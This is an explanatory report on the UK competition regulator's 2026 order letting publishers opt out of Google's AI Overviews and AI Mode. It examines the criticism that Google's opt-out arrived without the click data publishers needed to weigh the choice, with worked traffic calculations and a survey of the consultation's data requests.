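# The criticism that Google's AI search opt-out came without the traffic data to use it

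## Google's AI search features and the UK opt-out rule

Google Search now answers many queries with text that generative AI writes from web pages. This text appears above the usual list of links or replaces it. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of these answers without leaving Search altogether. Google began testing a setting for this the same day. Search Engine Journal, a search marketing trade publication, objected that week that publishers could not weigh the choice because Google would tell them how often their links appeared in the AI answers, but not how often anyone clicked them. Google added click data on 1 December 2026, two days before its deadline under the order.

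The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the legal text of the order, defines "publisher" as any party that makes content available on the web, so the term covers shops and hobbyist bloggers as well as newspapers.

### The AI features and how pages enter them

AI Overviews are summaries that Google puts at the top of the results page for some queries, with links to web pages in and around the text. AI Mode is a separate view of Search in which the user converses with an AI model and reads its answers instead of a results list. Google said in its 3 June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. Google also shows AI Overviews in Discover, a feed of stories on mobile phones that people scroll through without typing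 a query. This report calls all of these the AI features, and the listings outside them the ordinary results.

Web pages reach Google's AI answers in much the same way they reach its ordinary search results. Google's crawler, Googlebot, fetches a page, and Google adds it to its index. When someone searches, Google's systems retrieve relevant pages and supply their text to the model, which uses it to write or check an answer. Google then links to some of those pages. According to Google's guide for site owners, a page can be used or linked to in this way only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, the line or two of text beneath a listing's title.

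Grounding is the use of pages fetched for a particular query. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*, a summary for publishers, defines it as "formulating and fact checking" responses. In training, which happens earlier, Google adjusts the model's internal numbers using a huge body of text, and a page in that text may influence what the model writes without any link back to the publisher. Withdrawing a page from grounding keeps it out of new answers within days, but withdrawing it from training affects only future training. The CMA does not require Google to remove content that its models have already absorbed.

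Google measures visits from links in its AI features much as it does in ordinary results. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the company's definitions. An impression is one display of a site's link to a user, a click is one visit through such a link, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. Suppose AI Overviews give a gardening site 4,000 impressions and 60 AI clicks (clicks from links inside the AI features) in a week. The click-through rate is 60 ÷ 4,000, or 1.5%. If impressions double the next week and clicks stay at 60, the rate halves to 0.75%. A publisher who could see only the impressions would think the site had done better, even though it got no more visits from these links.

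### Why the earlier controls did not offer this choice

Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* (January 2026) lists several ways publishers could already restrict Google. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner states which crawlers may fetch which pages. A publisher that used it to block Googlebot would stop Google reading its pages for AI answers, but would also lose most of its presence in the ordinary results. The noindex instruction removes a page from Search completely.

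A publisher that refused Google-Extended could still find its articles summarised and linked in an AI Overview. Google-Extended is a name that publishers can list in robots.txt to refuse some AI uses of their content while still admitting Googlebot. Google introduced it to govern the training of its Gemini models, and it also governs grounding in Gemini Apps, the company's AI assistant outside Search. But AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search and use the pages that Googlebot collects for Search.

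In October 2026, Google said it would adopt a shared robots.txt instruction that would let publishers refuse training by several AI companies at once. According to *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google plans to support the instruction in 2027 and treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has set Google-Extended separately. This would simplify the choice about training but would not change grounding in Search.

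The nosnippet control did work on AI Overviews. It is an instruction in a page's code that stops Google from showing text from the page, and Google applies it to AI answers as well as ordinary listings. A publisher that used it therefore also lost the snippet in its ordinary listing, which left searchers with little more than a title. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) described the position, which had lasted about eighteen months, as a choice between accepting the AI features and losing conventional search visibility. That is true of noindex, which removes a page from search results. With nosnippet the page stayed listed, but the publisher risked losing ordinary clicks.

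### The order of 3 June 2026

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, meaning that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose binding rules on how the firm behaves in that activity. Designation is not a finding that the firm has broken competition law.

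The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. It had also found that news publishers were losing traffic since AI Overviews arrived, because fewer users clicked through to articles, according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping*. On 28 January 2026, the CMA opened a consultation on a draft rule to address concerns that publishers had too little choice over Google's use of their content in AI, too little information about that use, and poor attribution. Google replied the same day that it was exploring a specific opt-out for the AI features, and warned against controls that would make Search fragmented or confusing. By March, it was developing an opt-out.

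The final order, the publisher conduct requirement, was the first rule of its kind that the CMA had imposed on any firm. The first of its four parts, on controls, requires Google to let publishers withhold the content it collects for Search from both training and grounding, in the AI features and in AI services outside Search such as the Gemini assistant. Publishers must be able to withhold a single directory (a folder of the site, such as its recipes) or a single page from grounding in the AI features. Google must not get round a refusal by obtaining the same content elsewhere. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explains what it expects from Google, gives the example of knowingly paying a third party to crawl the site. The CMA would accept Google's use of open-source datasets whose makers obtained the content legally.

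The draft controls did not cover fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected material. Many respondents to the consultation feared that Google could fine-tune its search models on content that publishers had withheld from grounding, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the final order. Several respondents also wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that a publisher might feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews, given their prominence on the results page, and would then have to accept AI Mode too. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said that it had not "at this stage" seen a convincing case for more granular controls. A publisher therefore has to make a single decision about the AI features, even if one of them sends it readers and another sends almost none.

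The transparency part requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' content for training and grounding, and what each control does. It also requires Google to give publishers clear, detailed metrics on how users engage with their content in the AI features. The attribution part requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it.

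The last part forbids Google from retaliating against publishers that opt out by downranking them in the ordinary results or disadvantaging them there in other ways. The CMA adds in its interpretative notes that opting out should not make a publisher lose its snippets, as using nosnippet did. The protection is limited, since the notes are aimed at changes intended to penalise publishers, and the CMA concedes that Google may be unable to control every second-order effect of an opt-out on its ranking systems. Google may still advertise the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers over their use of the controls. The CMA wants such deals, and said in its press release that the opt-out would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment for content.

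Under the notice, the order came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after its date, and the duty to offer page-level control follows at nine months, on 3 March 2027. Search Engine Journal wrote in June that the rule "takes effect immediately", which does not match the notice. Google had no legal duty in June to supply engagement data or an opt-out, so the lack of click data was a fault in an early release, not a breach of the order. The order applies to AI output that Google shows to people in the UK and runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

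### What Google's opt-out does

The opt-out is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in Search. Google's help page for the setting, *Search generative AI control*, describes three options. A site can be included, which is the default, or excluded, and part of a site can inherit the choice made for the whole. Exclusion removes the site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, and stops Google from using the content to ground answers there, so the site receives no impressions or traffic from those features. The change generally takes a day or two, though cached copies can last longer.

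When a publisher opts out, Google can still write an AI answer from other sites' pages, and it warns that content on those pages may resemble the excluded publisher's. An AI Overview based on competitors' reports of the same event may therefore appear above a newspaper's ordinary listing even after the newspaper opts out. The setting also does not affect training, for which Google directs publishers to Google-Extended. It does not override a publisher's choices in services such as Google Ads, and Google may still use the pages to help its search systems understand language.

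Google promises not to use the opt-out setting as a ranking signal in parts of Search outside the AI features, but there is some doubt about where that boundary runs. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, mentions a report that opting out could remove a site from Top Stories, the row of news headlines, when Google shows that row inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed this. If the report is right, the site would lose its place within an AI feature, where neither Google's promise nor the order's wording on retaliation clearly protects the publisher.

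Google first offered the setting to some site owners in the UK, along with the AI performance report, a new Search Console report on how a site appears in the AI features. Some owners of US sites noticed the setting in their accounts over the summer. Google had released it to all websites worldwide by 31 August 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) recorded, although the order covers only what people in the UK see.

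The setting applies to the whole site unless the owner divides it into separate Search Console "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain, or every address that begins in a certain way, such as example.com/business/. Each property inherits the choice of the one above it until its owner overrides that choice. A newspaper could therefore exclude its recipes folder and leave its news in. Google described this arrangement on its help page while the setting was still in testing. In October it added that owners of a top-level domain would see a notification when a property beneath it departed from their choice (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). In practice, then, owners had directory-level control before 3 December.

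This form of control is somewhat clumsy because the publisher has to set up a property for each folder it wants to treat differently, and the method works only where a site's addresses follow its sections. A site that files every article by date cannot separate reviews from news this way. The order requires controls that work "effectively and efficiently" at directory level, and the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to explain how its controls meet that standard.

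Page-level control has the later deadline. Google told the CMA that it was feasible but would need the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a trade body, had told the regulator that a tag in the page's code would be enough, similar to ones that Google already supports. Until Google provides such a control, a publisher that wants to keep one article out of the AI features, and has no separate folder for it, can only use nosnippet, which also removes the text preview from the article's search listing.

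## The argument that publishers could not weigh the choice

Matt Southern, a senior news writer, made this objection in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. The AI performance report showed a site's impressions in the AI features but not its clicks or click-through rate, so publishers could opt out without knowing how much traffic they would lose.

Site owners could break the impressions down by page, country, device and date, as Southern noted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Tests AI Search Data, UK Requires Opt Out*. Google said it would add more data over time but did not say what. Southern pointed out that the CMA also expected clicks and click-through rates, and left open whether Google would supply them before the deadline. Google added both on 1 December, as Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026).

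Most of the search consultants whom Southern quoted welcomed the reports but complained that they left out clicks. Aleyda Solís said the reports also seemed to lack the prompts or topics behind each impression, but added "it's a start". Glenn Gabe, president of G-Squared Interactive, called the new reporting "Awesome" and the missing clicks "NOT Awesome". Joy Hawkins, who owns the agency Sterling Sky, wrote, "I can only imagine why they wouldn't include clicks." Natalie Arney, a freelance consultant, was more generous, comparing the opt-out to an exit door and saying the reports showed "what it would cost to walk through it". The reports were meant to show this but could not yet do so, because what a publisher loses by leaving is visits, which the reports did not count.

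Publishers made the same complaint in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, published on 8 June. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said there was "not enough data", and that with enough of it Reuters could decide very quickly. Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet expected many publishers to stay in because "they fear the unknown". Hawkins had hinted that Google was withholding click data because it would show few clicks. An unnamed head of search at a large lifestyle publisher said so directly, though nobody outside Google could check the claim in June.

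### The claim about "bounce clicks"

Southern also connected the missing data to a claim Google had been making for almost a year. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, says the visits publishers lose to AI Overviews are mostly "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and goes straight back to the results. She says people who want to read at length still click through.

Reid made this case on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast on 23 April 2026, and had used nearly the same phrase in a Wall Street Journal interview in October 2025. In a blog post in August 2025 she wrote that total clicks from Google's ordinary results were "relatively stable" year on year and that "quality clicks", from people who do not quickly return to the results, had increased. She gave no supporting data on any of the three occasions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation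 For AI Overview Traffic Loss*. Outside researchers had counted total clicks and could not separate out the short visits.

The claim matters to the opt-out because a publisher that has lost only bounce clicks has lost little worth recovering. Southern was right that publishers could not test the claim without AI click data, but even with that data they could test it only partly. A publisher that could recognise visitors from the AI features could check whether they stay longer than visitors from the ordinary results. Longer stays would fit Reid's account but not prove it, because nobody can time the visits that AI Overviews prevented. Older records might show that the pages with the most short visits had since lost the most traffic, but they would not show that AI Overviews were the cause.

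### The choice as a calculation

Southern did not put his argument in numbers, but it is easy to do so. A publisher that opts out loses all its AI clicks. Call the lost clicks A. The publisher may also gain some clicks in the ordinary results, because a user who would have read its material in an AI answer, or followed a link from there, may go to its ordinary listing instead. Call these extra clicks R. Then:

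change in visits = R − A

A is the number of AI impressions multiplied by the click-through rate. In June, publishers knew the impressions and nothing else in the equation.

Suppose a hypothetical publisher has 1,000,000 AI impressions a month and would gain 10,000 clicks in the ordinary results by opting out. If its click-through rate in the AI features is 0.5%, it would lose 5,000 AI clicks and end up with 5,000 more visits overall. At 3%, it would lose 30,000 AI clicks and end up with 20,000 fewer visits. At 1%, its total would not change. Google's June report would have shown the same million impressions in every case, so a publisher could not tell from impressions alone even whether opting out would increase or reduce its visits.

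Click data provides A, but R is still unknown because it depends on how users would behave on results pages Google has not yet shown them. The table keeps the invented publisher's million impressions and varies R as well.

| Click-through rate in the AI features | AI clicks lost (A) | Change in visits if R = 2,000 | Change if R = 10,000 | Change if R = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | −3,000 | +5,000 | +35,000 |
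| 3% | 30,000 | −28,000 | −20,000 | +10,000 |

Both rows contain losses and gains, so even a publisher that knows its exact click-through rate may not know whether its visits would rise or fall. Wilson-Beales made the same point on the day the click data arrived, writing that the new reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

Click data does give an upper limit on the loss. As long as opting out does not reduce a site's clicks in the ordinary results, R cannot be less than zero and the site cannot lose more than A. For a site with 2,000,000 visits a month from Google, a maximum loss of 5,000 would be trivial (0.25%) and one of 30,000 would be modest (1.5%). In June the same site could not set a limit below its entire traffic from Google, because its figures mixed AI clicks with ordinary ones. This is the best reason to think the missing click data mattered, even though it would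 not have settled the question.

For news sites the limit may not hold, because opting out might also remove them from the Top Stories rows that Google shows inside AI Overviews. In August, Southern reported figures from NewzDash, a company that tracks how visible publishers are in Google's news results, in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. When NewzDash found a Top Stories row in a trending news search, the row was inside an AI Overview 15.5% of the time in the US and 17.46% in the UK. NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes or dates. If Google does not count clicks on such a row as AI clicks, then A understates what a news site could lose.

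Visits also differ in value. If each extra ordinary visit earns the publisher v_R and each lost AI visit earned it v_A, the change in income is (v_R × R) − (v_A × A). Suppose the invented publisher gains 10,000 ordinary visits worth 1p each and loses 5,000 AI visits worth 3p each. It then has 5,000 more visits but £50 less income. If Reid is right that the clicks AI Overviews remove are mostly bounce clicks, the clicks a publisher wins back by opting out will tend to be worth little.

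The CMA accepted in its final decision that publishers need to understand the value of traffic from the AI features to make an effective choice. In June they had no way to work out that value. A site's own analytics could show how long visitors from Google stayed and whether they bought anything, as Search Engine Journal noted in August, but could not identify which of them had come through the AI features.

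### Whether publishers needed the data to decide

One reply to Southern is that Google owed publishers neither the data nor the opt-out until December, so a publisher could leave the setting alone for six months and decide once it had the click data. That fairly answers the claim that Google forced publishers to choose without the data. But publishers that objected to the AI features would remain in them while they waited, because Google includes every site by default. The Financial Times and two news trade bodies had told the CMA during its consultation that six months was longer than Google needed and would delay relief from harm that was already well evidenced. The CMA said it recognised the importance of speed, but kept the six months.

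Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, thought the opt-out default was as much of a problem as the missing data. He told Digiday that if publishers had to opt in, Google would have to prove to them why they should let it use their content. Will Hayter, who runs digital markets at the CMA, considers this debate overblown. He told Press Gazette that Google could in principle comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out.

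Some publishers will not base their decision on traffic. In the consultation, Corint Media and the Movement for an Open Web argued that publishers had let Google crawl their pages so that it could list and link to them, and that using the pages to write AI answers goes beyond that permission. A publisher that agrees might opt out even if it expected to lose 20,000 visits a month. Digiday thought that subscription-based and niche outlets might be tempted to try opting out, since they may care more about protecting the value of their work than about a few extra visits from search. Publishers that depend on advertising have much less freedom to do this.

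Other publishers want to use the threat of leaving to get paid, and for them the click data matters more. The threat is credible only if the publisher could withstand the loss. In June, Google could count the clicks on its own pages, so it knew what each site would lose by opting out. The sites did not know, which weakened their negotiating position. Some publishers may already have given up the threat. Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, reported that new deals with Google mean publishers cannot opt out of AI indexing.

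The most practical reply is that a publisher can opt out and see what happens. Google began acting on the setting on 17 June, and a publisher that dislikes the result can opt back in. At a Press Gazette conference in London around the start of July, speakers urged publishers to experiment, and the audience heard that it would be a "travesty" if no publisher used the option. Andraos said that Reuters would probably run tests.

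A trial also makes most of the missing data unnecessary. The publisher can compare its total visits from Google before and after the change. The opt-out changes that total by R − A, so the publisher does not need to know R or A separately. Even without click data from Google, publishers could have learned something about how opting out affects their traffic, and to that extent Southern's argument was too strong.

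Publishers would struggle to separate the effect of the opt-out from everything else that moves a site's traffic. For the site with 2,000,000 monthly visits from Google, a gain of 5,000 is 0.25%, which a busy week of news would hide. Even a loss of 20,000 is only 1%. Google's ranking changes also affect traffic. Its May core update, a broad revision of how it ranks pages, took 11 days and finished on 2 June, and was the fourth confirmed update of the year. A publisher could get a clearer answer by excluding one folder of its site and comparing it with similar folders that stay in, which would also put less of its income at risk. But this test would show only what happens when that publisher leaves and its competitors stay.

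### Whether better data would make the opt-out usable

Some critics think the main obstacle to opting out is competition between publishers, which click data would do little to address. Forrest called the order "a win for Google". He told Digiday that hardly any publishers would dare to opt out, partly because they lacked data and partly because they feared losing ground to rivals. Google could then cite the low take-up as proof that publishers were happy with AI search. He also worried that the European Commission would copy the UK's approach and treat it as a reason not to go further.

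Todd Davies, a doctoral student in competition law at University College London, called the opt-out "little more than a consolation prize". He and Spencer Cohen of Oxford had made the full argument in April, while the rule was still a proposal, in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026). They argue that AI Overviews harm publishers by keeping users on Google who would otherwise have visited their sites, and that an opt-out does not address this harm because it leaves the AI Overviews in place.

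They give the example of a subscription newspaper that has opted out of AI Overviews and spends years investigating an elected official. When it publishes, its rivals write up the findings without doing their own reporting. Google's AI Overview then draws on the rivals' articles and links to them, and users get the answer without visiting the newspaper. In the calculation, the newspaper has given up A and R is close to zero, and it has also lost the credit for its story.

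People who advise companies on search have reached a similar conclusion. A column in Search Engine Land, another search marketing publication, argued that when a site opts out "the only thing that changes is which brands are eligible to appear". Before the order, Rahul Jain, whose company Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, wrote that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped them.

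How far this is true depends on how easily Google can replace the publisher's material. For a news story that twenty sites have covered, R could plausibly be close to zero. But Cohen and Davies also warn that opt-outs would make AI Overviews less accurate, especially on specialist subjects where only a few sites have good answers. If they are right, a specialist site that opts out removes material that Google cannot easily replace. The site might then win back a fair number of readers or have some bargaining power.

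Their evidence on what publishers would lose by opting out is weaker than the example. They cite figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, in which sites cited in an AI Overview had a click-through rate in the ordinary results almost three times as high as sites that were not cited. But the sites that Google cites may be better known or more relevant, and users might have clicked on them more often anyway. A publisher therefore cannot use the comparison to predict how opting out would affect its own clicks.

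R also depends on how many publishers leave. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still draw on the others, and the result may look like the R = 2,000 column of the table. If every newspaper that covered the story opted out, Google would have much less to write from, and R might be closer to 40,000. Publishers might all do better by leaving together even if each would do worse by leaving alone. Data on a single site's clicks can't solve that problem. Cohen and Davies think the CMA should at least have required Google to pay licence fees. They leave the design of such a scheme to others, and concede that an EU law letting publishers demand fees suffered from the same imbalance of bargaining power.

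The CMA had heard the objection before it made the order. In February, it discussed the draft with 43 businesses, ten trade associations and an academic institution. One participant said that if a publisher opted out, Google could replace its content with a competitor's, according to the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026), a note of the meeting. A few publishers added that if AI features took up more and more of the results page, opting out of them would amount to leaving Search.

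In its final decision, the CMA acknowledged these concerns but maintained that the order would help to correct the imbalance of power between Google and publishers. It reasoned partly that every publisher whose content Google shows to UK users gets the same options, wherever the publisher is based. This reduces the risk that a publisher that opts out will lose traffic to rivals that cannot. It does not reduce the risk of losing traffic to rivals that choose not to opt out, which is the case that worries Forrest and Davies.

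The CMA also promised to monitor traffic data and any deals between publishers and Google, which could indicate that Google has more reason to pay for content. It will track which types of publisher use the opt-out and try to identify what stops the others. This partly addresses Forrest's fear, since a regulator that asks why publishers stay in is less likely to assume that low take-up means they are content. At the February meeting, the CMA said it intended to wait 12 months after imposing the rule before deciding whether to take further action. By June, it said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed, but it did not specify what would make that work necessary.

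## What data publishers asked for and what the regulator required

Publishers were asking the CMA for AI click data almost a year before the order. On 7 July 2025, while it was still deciding whether to designate Google, the regulator met 17 publishers and five trade associations. At the time, Search Console combined visits from the AI features with all other visits from Search, and the CMA asked what information would help. In *SearchSMS* (2025), the CMA's note of the meeting, one participant said click-through rate was the key to revenue, and wanted to know how often content appeared in an AI Overview without anyone clicking. Others cared less about visits. One thought "referred traffic" could mislead. Another wanted to know how often Google used its content in AI Overviews, in training and in grounding, so that it could work out what the content was worth to Google.

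Throughout the next year, publishers asked for data on what Google's traffic is worth to them, which they need to know before opting out. They also asked for data on what their content is worth to Google, which they need to know before naming a price. The CMA granted the core of the first request and almost none of the second.

Publishers could not easily gather the figures themselves. They could write a program that ran thousands of searches and recorded whose links appeared, but Google told the CMA that this, known as scraping, breaks its terms of service. Scraping also would not have shown how often people clicked the links. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the regulator that it could not reliably check its referrals from AI Overviews or AI Mode, and that manual checks were impossible at scale.

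The draft order of January 2026 covered impressions, clicks and click-through rates for all the AI features together. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which set out the draft, said publishers could use these figures to decide whether to stay in the AI features and to learn which content does well there. The regulator did not propose the same duty for the Gemini assistant, because it expected competition from other assistants to push Google into giving publishers the information they needed.

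### The respondents and their interests

The consultation drew replies from well beyond the newspaper industry. The rail ticket seller Trainline and the flight comparison site Skyscanner asked for more data, as did the BBC, the Financial Times, the European Publishers Council and the News Media Alliance, which represents American publishers. SCiDA, an academic project that compares the regulation of digital markets in the EU, the UK and Germany, also asked for more.

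Some respondents complained that the combined figures were misleading as well as incomplete. An online marketplace whose name the CMA withheld gave an example in *[REDACTED] response to the CMA’s consultation on proposed Google search conduct requirements* (2026). Google often told one of the marketplace's companies that it had performed in "Position 0", which used to mean the top of the search results but now meant an appearance in an AI Overview, which brought far fewer clicks. An unnamed publisher described the same problem in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*.

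The News Media Association asked for parity. It wanted Google to report on the AI features in the same detail as it already did on ordinary search, and in real time. It also wanted several things that the draft did not include:

- click-through rates in the AI features set against those in the ordinary results
- whether, and how often, Google shows advertising beside AI answers that rely on publishers' content
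- the kinds of query that lead Google to use that content
- whether the answer went to a person or to an AI agent, a program acting on someone's behalf

The Professional Publishers Association, a trade body for magazine and business publishers, wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a way to recognise visits from each, and information on how often and why Google crawls its members' pages.

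These respondents openly had money at stake. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* gave two reasons for wanting more detailed data, the first of which was a better bargaining position. The News Media Association likewise wanted enough transparency to support bargaining. Google would bear the expense of building any new metric, so a long list of requests does not show that publishers need everything on it. The number of respondents also overstates how many were independent, because the Guardian and the Financial Times are members of the News Media Association and also submitted their own responses.

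The testimony is good evidence of what publishers could not see, because anyone with a Search Console account could check it and the CMA agreed that the figures were mixed together, but it is much weaker evidence of what publishers would do with better figures. The CMA published no test of whether publishers decide differently once they have the data, and some of the responses give reason for doubt. For two companies, the missing click data was not the main obstacle to opting out. The marketplace was "eager" for engagement data so that it could direct its content team, but said it could not realistically leave AI Overviews. The unnamed publisher said it was extremely unlikely to use any of the controls without a guarantee that opting out would not affect its ranking in ordinary search.

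The table lists the main requests, with Google's answers as given in the CMA's final decision. The CMA removed some passages of those answers as confidential.

| Request | Google's answer | Did the CMA require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions, clicks and click-through rate in the AI features | No objection in the decision | Yes, for all AI features combined |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | The features are merging, and separate figures would be volatile | No: it saw no convincing case that publishers need them |
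| The queries that trigger AI answers | No specific answer in the decision | No: the draft's metrics are enough |
| How often Google crawls pages, and why | Separate crawlers would bring no improvement; no answer on the data alone | No: publishers do not need it to make an informed choice |
| The effect on traffic compared with ordinary search | No specific answer in the decision | No: the draft's metrics are enough |
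| Click quality, such as depth of visit, conversion and ads on the query | Publishers already have the tools to judge it, and rivals would face no such duty | In part: Google should identify visits from the AI features, and publishers can judge quality themselves |
| Whether a visitor is a person or a machine | No specific answer in the decision | No separate ruling |

### Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode

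Sixteen respondents asked for separate figures, the most common request about data. They argued mainly that people use the two features differently. OpenAttribution's *CMA Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), a response to a companion order on how Google ranks sites, objected to treating the features as equivalent. The unnamed publisher expected to have to adapt its content to each feature separately. Combined figures would not show it which feature sent more readers, or whether a change made for one of them had worked.

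Before the consultation, Google told the CMA that separate reporting would not be "future proof", because individual features change, and that it had never reported separately on each feature of its ordinary search results. The unnamed publisher replied that AI Overviews and AI Mode were the first significant new search interfaces in decades, so Google would need a handful of categories at most. Guardian Media Group thought that Google could resolve the first objection whenever it liked and that the second was merely a reason to continue an unsatisfactory practice. It also noted that Search Console already reported on Discover separately.

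By the time of the final decision, Google had changed its emphasis. It said that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly worked as one, since a user can continue the same query from the first to the second, and that splitting the clicks between them would misrepresent what the user did. It added that separate figures would be highly volatile and hard to compare over time, while a combined figure would be steadier and more useful for planning content. The CMA withheld Google's explanation of what would cause the volatility, so outsiders cannot judge that part of the argument. Google's argument supports publishing a combined figure, but it gives little reason to withhold the separate ones, because publishers could add them together to get the steadier total.

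The CMA sided with Google anyway. In January it had said it was unclear what publishers could do with separate figures, and invited evidence. In June it left the required level of detail unchanged, saying it had not seen a convincing case for more. It did not answer the respondents' arguments individually.

The CMA could have defended its ruling better by pointing out that the opt-out covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher that uses it loses the clicks from both. A site that gets 4,500 clicks a month from AI Overviews and 500 from AI Mode would lose 5,000 clicks by opting out, and would lose the same number if the split were reversed. Separate figures would matter a great deal if publishers could leave one feature and stay in the other, but the CMA had refused that too. The unnamed publisher said that it was highly unlikely to leave all of Google's AI features together, and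 so might not opt out at all unless it could choose between them.

Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode could still help a publisher estimate, but only roughly, how many ordinary clicks it might regain by leaving both. It might regain more from AI Overviews, which leave the ordinary listings on the page, than from AI Mode, which replaces them. The respondents did not base their case on this.

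### Queries, crawling and advertising

Two news trade bodies, the News Media Association and the News Media Alliance, asked to be told which types of query bring up an AI answer or lead Google to use a publisher's content in one. The marketplace wanted the number of "grounding queries", the searches an AI system runs to find material, which may differ from what the user typed. For example, someone who asks which pram to buy for a small flat might trigger searches for folding prams, pram widths and recent reviews.

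According to the CMA's note of its February 2026 meeting, one participant said that knowing which queries led to which answers would let publishers find errors in Google's summaries without relying on chance. A publisher can withdraw a page that Google keeps summarising wrongly, but it has to know about the errors first.

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft announced a report that shows site owners how its search engine, Bing, uses their pages in AI answers, including the grounding queries and the pages cited. The unnamed publisher took this as proof that Google could do the same. Guardian Media Group called it a start but not a blueprint, because Microsoft left out clicks, and therefore click-through rates, so publishers could not tell what a citation was worth to them. Four months later, Google released its own report, which also left out clicks and click-through rates.

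Requests about crawling and advertising had more to do with payment. Five respondents, including DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, Metro and New Scientist, wanted to know how often Google crawled their content and for what purpose. DMG Media said this information would help in commercial negotiations. The unnamed publisher asked for a list of the pages Google had fetched, showing which ones it had used for the search index, training and fine-tuning. The News Media Association's request about advertising had a similar purpose, since a newspaper would want to know how often Google earns money from ads beside answers built on its reporting before discussing a fee.

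None of this data would show a publisher how many visits it would lose by opting out. The CMA designed its metrics to inform that decision and had postponed the question of payment, so it was consistent in refusing to require the data. In a separate dispute, most of the publishers who wanted the data thought the CMA should not have postponed the payment question.

### Whether separate crawlers would give better data

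Many respondents wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. They included the BBC, Guardian Media Group, DMG Media and Cloudflare, a company that sells website owners tools for controlling crawlers. They argued partly that separate crawlers would give publishers better data. A crawler gives its name when it fetches a page, and the publisher's server logs the visit. Googlebot fetches pages for both search and AI, so the log does not show which purpose a visit served. With separate crawlers, a publisher could see from its own logs, in real time, how often Google visited for each purpose. It could also block the AI crawler directly instead of trusting Google to keep the two uses separate.

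The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work about as well as better controls, but not that they would work better. Google could still pass pages from one system to another after fetching them, so someone would have to check its internal processes either way. The CMA also thought publishers did not need the extra data to make an informed choice.

The remaining issue was cost, and the law obliges the CMA to pick the least onerous of equally effective options. Google called crawler separation an extreme structural remedy. Guardian Media Group and DMG Media said that separation would add little to the load on their servers. The CMA replied that small costs become large ones across all the sites in Google's index. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already ran separate crawlers, and others noted that Google itself had several. The CMA thought these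 crawlers were a poor guide to the cost of a second crawler for the whole web. It cited figures that put Googlebot at about half of all web crawling in May 2025 and Google's image crawler at 3.3%.

The case for separate crawlers is weaker on data than its supporters suggested. A server log records when Google fetched a page, not how often Google used it or whether anyone clicked. Guardian Media Group itself raised this problem in a note on caching, or storing a copy for later use. Google might crawl an article once and use the stored copy in many answers. A publisher that counted one visit from an AI crawler would not know whether Google had used the article in one answer or ten thousand. Being able to block a crawler directly is a real advantage because it gives publishers more control, but it would not give them this data.

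### The effect on traffic compared with ordinary search

Publishers also wanted to compare the AI features with ordinary search. Guardian Media Group made the most precise request. It asked Google for separate click-through rates for ordinary links on traditional results pages and ordinary links beneath an AI Overview. It considered this comparison necessary for deciding whether to opt out. The European Publishers Council also asked for metrics on how the AI features affect traffic.

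Of the data the CMA declined to require, this comes closest to showing how many ordinary clicks a publisher would win back, which is the missing half of the opt-out calculation. Suppose a newspaper's ordinary links have a click-through rate of 4% on pages without an AI Overview and 2% beneath one, and Google shows those links beneath AI Overviews a million times a month. If the AI Overviews disappeared and the rate rose to 4%, the newspaper would gain 20,000 clicks a month.

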